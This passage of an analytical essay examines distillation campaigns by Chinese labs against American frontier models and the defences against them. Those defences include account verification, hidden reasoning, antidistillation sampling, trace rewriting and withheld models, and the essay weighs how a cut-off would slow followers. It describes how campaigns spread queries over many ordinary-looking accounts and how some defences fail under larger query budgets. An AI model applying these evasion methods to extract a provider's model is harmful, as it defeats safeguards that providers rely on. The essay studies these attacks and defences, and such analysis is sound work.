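*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Retaliating against OpenAI or Anthropic would achieve little, because they do hardly any business in China. According to Just Security, Beijing would more likely restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths itself. Washington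 held off on listing DeepSeek in June, which suggests that the risk of a wider dispute already limits what it will do about distillation.

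## What happens when access is restricted

A follower that depends on a leader's models should slow down when it loses access to them. Leaders have tried to cut followers off by checking accounts, hiding their models' reasoning, altering answers so that models trained on them learn less, and keeping some models off the market. Followers have still found ways to get access, so nobody has yet observed a complete cut-off. But Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and paused general releases of new frontier models in November, so better evidence should emerge in 2027.

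### Checking who is asking

When Anthropic disclosed the campaigns against Claude in February, it said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It had also built classifiers to detect distillation and was sharing technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for providers to verify customers' identities as banks do, especially those of heavy users.

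Such checks would take some of honest customers' time and privacy, and checking only heavy users would miss campaigns like Alibaba's alleged one, whose accounts averaged 26 exchanges a day. To catch such a campaign, a provider has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are connected. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, judge from published reports that providers have probably done this only in hindsight.

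### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' full traces since o1, and Anthropic and Google also show customers summaries instead. This makes it harder for customers to check how a model reached its answer. Providers can't hide all the reasoning, because it is often what the customer wants. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher who asks for a proof needs all its steps, which are the same steps a lab needs to train on it.

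OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1. R1-Zero had learned to reason without example solutions. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences, including showing summaries instead of the full reasoning, made little difference to how well small student models did at mathematics after the models were trained further with reinforcement learning.

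Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's newer defences cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

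Even a reduction this large could leave a follower with a useful amount of text. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's alleged campaign produced 288 to 720 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 29 to 72 billion, more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. A 99% cut would leave 3 to 7 billion, about as much as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Not all of Alibaba's text would have been reasoning, so these figures are only a rough guide. Anthropic's estimate also excludes any distillation it failed to detect.

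The new defences will block some honest customers' requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that Anthropic can still charge for a legitimate request it blocks. If the rate applies to individual requests, a company whose coding agents send 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked. The errors may mainly affect people who ask for detailed reasoning, such as researchers and teachers.

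### Answers that teach badly

Instead of blocking a request, a provider can send an answer that is correct but hard to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. They can't know which student a follower will train, so they use a small stand-in model. They make a second copy of the stand-in and change its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. For each possible next token w, they calculate

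Δ(w) = [log p₂(w) − log p₁(w)]/ε

where p₁ is the probability from the original stand-in, p₂ is the probability from the worsened copy, and ε is the size of the change. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the original does, training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher therefore favours such tokens. At a temperature of 1, it picks w with a probability proportional to

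q(w)·exp(λ·Δ(w))

where q(w) is its normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would normally write "therefore" 70% of the time and "so" 30%. If λ·Δ is 0 for "therefore" and 1 for "so", it now writes "so" 54% of the time. One such change does little, but a long trace contains thousands of tokens.

In Savani and colleagues' tests, the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, but training on its traces made students worse. Making the teacher's answers more random had the same effect on students only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

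*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) edits the teacher's reasoning only after the teacher has finished. A small model reduces the reasoning to a list of steps and records which steps depend on which. A program then merges some of the steps, and the teacher rewrites the result in dense, formal prose without the intermediate derivations. The final answer stays the same.

They compared this with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, which fine-tunes the teacher's last layer so that its text differs from what typical students would write. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 7B teacher and a 3B Llama student on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects).

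| Defence | Teacher, GSM8K | Student, GSM8K | Teacher, MMLU-Pro | Student, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 66 | 51 | 30 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 72 | 28 | 34 | 19 |
| DOGe | 92 | 62 | 50 | 24 |
| Answer-then-Edit | 91 | 19 | 51 | 9 |

Antidistillation sampling greatly lowers the student's scores, but it also lowers the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points, or about a fifth. Javaheri and colleagues think providers would probably not accept even a loss of a tenth. DOGe has almost no effect on the teacher's accuracy but barely protects it from distillation. Answer-then-Edit lowers the student's scores most and leaves the teacher's unchanged, though it roughly doubles the processing needed for each answer. Antidistillation sampling took at least 1.85 times as long again on the harder benchmarks.

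The teacher's accuracy measures only part of what customers lose. An AI judge rated Answer-then-Edit's text at most 6.2% less natural than the original, compared with 27 to 47% for antidistillation sampling. But Answer-then-Edit deliberately removes the working, so its text can read naturally and still explain poorly. On GSM8K, reducing the reasoning to a list of steps was enough to lower the Llama student's score from 66% to 44%, and someone using the model to learn mathematics would also lose the details that were removed.

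A similar method, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), cut student models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, close to random guessing.

A provider could spare most customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, compare the teacher's internal activity when it writes normally and when it writes in a particular style. They average the difference and add it to the teacher's activity whenever a flagged account sends a request. The styles include filling the answer with jargon and pursuing a wrong approach before correcting it. This needs little extra computation, and they report that it consistently made students worse. But they assume that the provider can already detect suspicious accounts well. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get strange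 answers without knowing why.

How well any of these defences appears to work depends on what the tester assumes about the follower. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, distinguish the number of different questions a lab has (its data budget) from the number of requests it can send (its query budget). Earlier tests of antidistillation sampling set both budgets at 5,231 and found that the defence cut a student's accuracy by about 40%. With the same questions but a larger query budget, the loss could be only a few percent. Libon and colleagues suggest that tests allow the follower at least as many requests as an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the altered service.

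The students in these tests were also far smaller than the models a follower lab would train, mostly 1B to 3B parameters. Students of that size learn poorly even from a strong teacher's ordinary reasoning traces, so dense, incomplete text may hurt them more than it would hurt a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Altered answers can do only limited damage to a lab that tests its models. If training on them makes a student worse, the lab can return to the earlier version, losing only the time and money it spent on that training.

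### Keeping models back

A leader can also decline to sell a model. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, but its later releases withheld much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted users get Mythos, which answers more requests in biology and cybersecurity. A follower with access to Fable can therefore still collect most of the model's knowledge of programming, mathematics and office work.

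Hacking is the best place to look for an effect of restricted access, because it was among the abilities Anthropic guarded most closely. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits 4.2 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. GLM-5.3's predecessor had been four to seven months behind on hacking, so restricting Mythos caused no obvious delay in exploit building. However, GLM-5.3 still trailed on longer attacks, and it might have arrived sooner if Z.ai had been able to use Mythos.

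But this may not have been a real cut-off. Anthropic says that Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Fable 5's safeguards blocked one rival's attempt to do this. Both accounts can be true, because other American models were available. Either Z.ai found another teacher or it didn't need one for most of the improvement, and we can't tell which from the timing.

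Leaders also have models that nobody outside can buy. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic had two successors to Mythos 5 in August, and its staff were already using the stronger one heavily. Followers can't distil a model that stays inside the company, but the company can use it to train its next one.

In November, Anthropic went further and announced that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The purpose was safety, but the pause also keeps followers from distilling those models. The Claude models already on sale remain available, and followers can still turn to other companies for newer teachers. The pause doesn't apply to OpenAI, for example, whose GPT-6 Astra had become a popular target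 for Chinese labs by October.

### What could replace a leader's outputs

A lab that lost access to every American model could still use the outputs it had already collected, and it could pay people to write new examples. American labs buy worked solutions from experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has a less developed market for this data, but it has plenty of experts. At an assumed $100 per solution, 1,000 examples would cost $100,000, and 1,000 examples have been enough to get a strong pretrained model to start reasoning. Replacing all 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models would cost $80 million, while buying the same amount of text from a model would cost less than $300,000. People can therefore replace a teacher model when a lab needs a small number of excellent examples, but not when it needs hundreds of thousands.

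A lab's own earlier models can supply most of the training data. Microsoft fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 on about a million of its own successful traces, and DeepSeek used R1-Zero's solutions to start training R1. This works only for problems that the earlier model can sometimes solve, so the lab needs a different source for the rest.

Open-weight models are another source, and nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. They are also better teachers than closed models in one respect, because the student can be trained on their full probabilities and unedited reasoning. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 in this way for Inkling, at least for text. But many of the best open-weight models come from the same Chinese labs that would lose access. Moonshot can't move past its present level just by copying its own model, Kimi K3. If K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, later open models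 may improve more slowly without access to Claude.

These substitutes can replace most of what a teacher model provides to a lab catching up on established skills. They are much less effective for skills a leader has only just developed, which is presumably why MiniMax moved half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

### How much a cut-off would matter

People who expect little harm from a cut-off argue that a teacher's text mainly gets reinforcement learning started, and that most of the improvement comes later, from the student's own attempts. The difficult parts are building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and running the training efficiently, and a lab has to learn to do these itself.

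Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues partly support this. They trained small models on the same mathematics questions, either by distillation from a somewhat larger model or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked better in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Distillation increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. The teacher's contribution was still visible after reinforcement learning, so distillation did more than save time at the start.

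They could test the combination only on models of up to 3B parameters, with a teacher of at most 14B. When DeepSeek's much stronger R1 taught a 32B model, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME 2024. A teacher probably matters more when it is far ahead of the student and the problems are hard. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a few of the teacher's examples raise its success rate to 5%, it needs about 20 attempts for each success it can learn from instead of 1,000. Without the examples, a lab would need about fifty times as much computing power for such problems, and followers are short of compute.

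The argument also works better for mathematics than for writing or advice, where no program can check the answer. For those tasks, a lab may want the teacher to judge answers throughout training. It could use its own model instead, but a weaker judge would miss some errors a stronger one would catch.

If labs distill because they lack data, restricted access should hurt independent labs such as Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek most. They have fewer alternatives than Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have data from their own products and more money to pay experts. But the largest campaign Anthropic has described was allegedly Alibaba's. Shopping and messaging data contain little expert reasoning, so a large company may also want a stronger model's outputs. Alibaba may want them because they are cheap, not because it needs them, and could still cope better than the independent labs without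 them.

A cut-off could help followers in the long run if Kevin Xu is right that relying on distillation keeps them from learning how to lead. Followers would move researchers from copying to inventing. In the earlier example from the catch-up model, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the follower's own efforts triple its effective compute, and copying closes the gap at a rate of 0.8. If a cut-off halved that rate, the follower's own efforts would have to deliver growth of about 5.5-fold a year, instead of threefold, to keep the gap from widening. That is a lot to expect from reassigning staff, especially while chips are scarce.

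American officials expect a much larger effect, since security agencies call distillation the core of these labs' strategy. This view assumes that followers have no good substitute for leaders' outputs, and that outputs account for most of what followers copy. GLM-5.3 is hard to reconcile with it unless Z.ai had plenty of access to other strong hacking models. Followers also copy published methods, hire people who know them, and learn from a leader's release that something is possible, none of which requires an account with the leader. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour strong measures, concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed".

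### What a slowdown would look like

The same example shows how quickly a difference could appear. The table gives the follower's lag in months, depending on how much of its copying relied on the leader's outputs. It assumes the outputs stop helping on the first day and nothing replaces them.

| Months after the cut-off | None of the copying | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
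| 3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 11.1 |

If outputs account for half the copying, the lag grows by less than two months in a year and eventually settles at about seven months. That growth would be hard to detect, since the same benchmark scores can give a lag of four, six or seven months depending on the method. If outputs account for all the copying, the lag grows by three months in the first half-year and keeps growing, which should be detectable even with rough measurements.

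Any effect will also be delayed, because followers can keep using text they collected before October, and models already in training will have been trained on some of it. The first models that Anthropic's defences could have affected much will therefore probably appear in spring 2027. A large effect might be clear by the end of that year, while a moderate one could take until 2028. If followers can still get access through OpenAI or Google, even a long wait would show only how much they depended on Claude.

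A longer lag alone wouldn't show that losing access to distillation had slowed the follower labs, because the Commerce Department's restrictions on overseas computing power took effect during the same period, on 19 November. A shortage of chips should slow most kinds of training. Losing a teacher model should do the most damage in skills that programs can't easily check, and at labs that relied heavily on it. If MiniMax fell behind in those skills while DeepSeek, which allegedly used Claude far less, kept pace, the loss of distillation would be a better explanation than the chip shortage. The pattern would be more convincing if it lasted for two generations of models and appeared on private tests.

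A slowdown by the leader could hide a slowdown among followers. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model, by six weeks or more according to Amodei. If this held back the whole frontier by that much, it could offset a slowdown among followers about as large as the six-month figure in the "half" column. Analysts would also have to date the frontier by when leaders finished their models, because a pause on releases makes followers look closer than they are.

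The result would matter to anyone who wants leaders to slow down further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If followers keep needing new teacher models, leaders could pause for longer than the current lag suggests before anyone overtook them. Otherwise, the time available depends mainly on how fast followers can improve using their own models.
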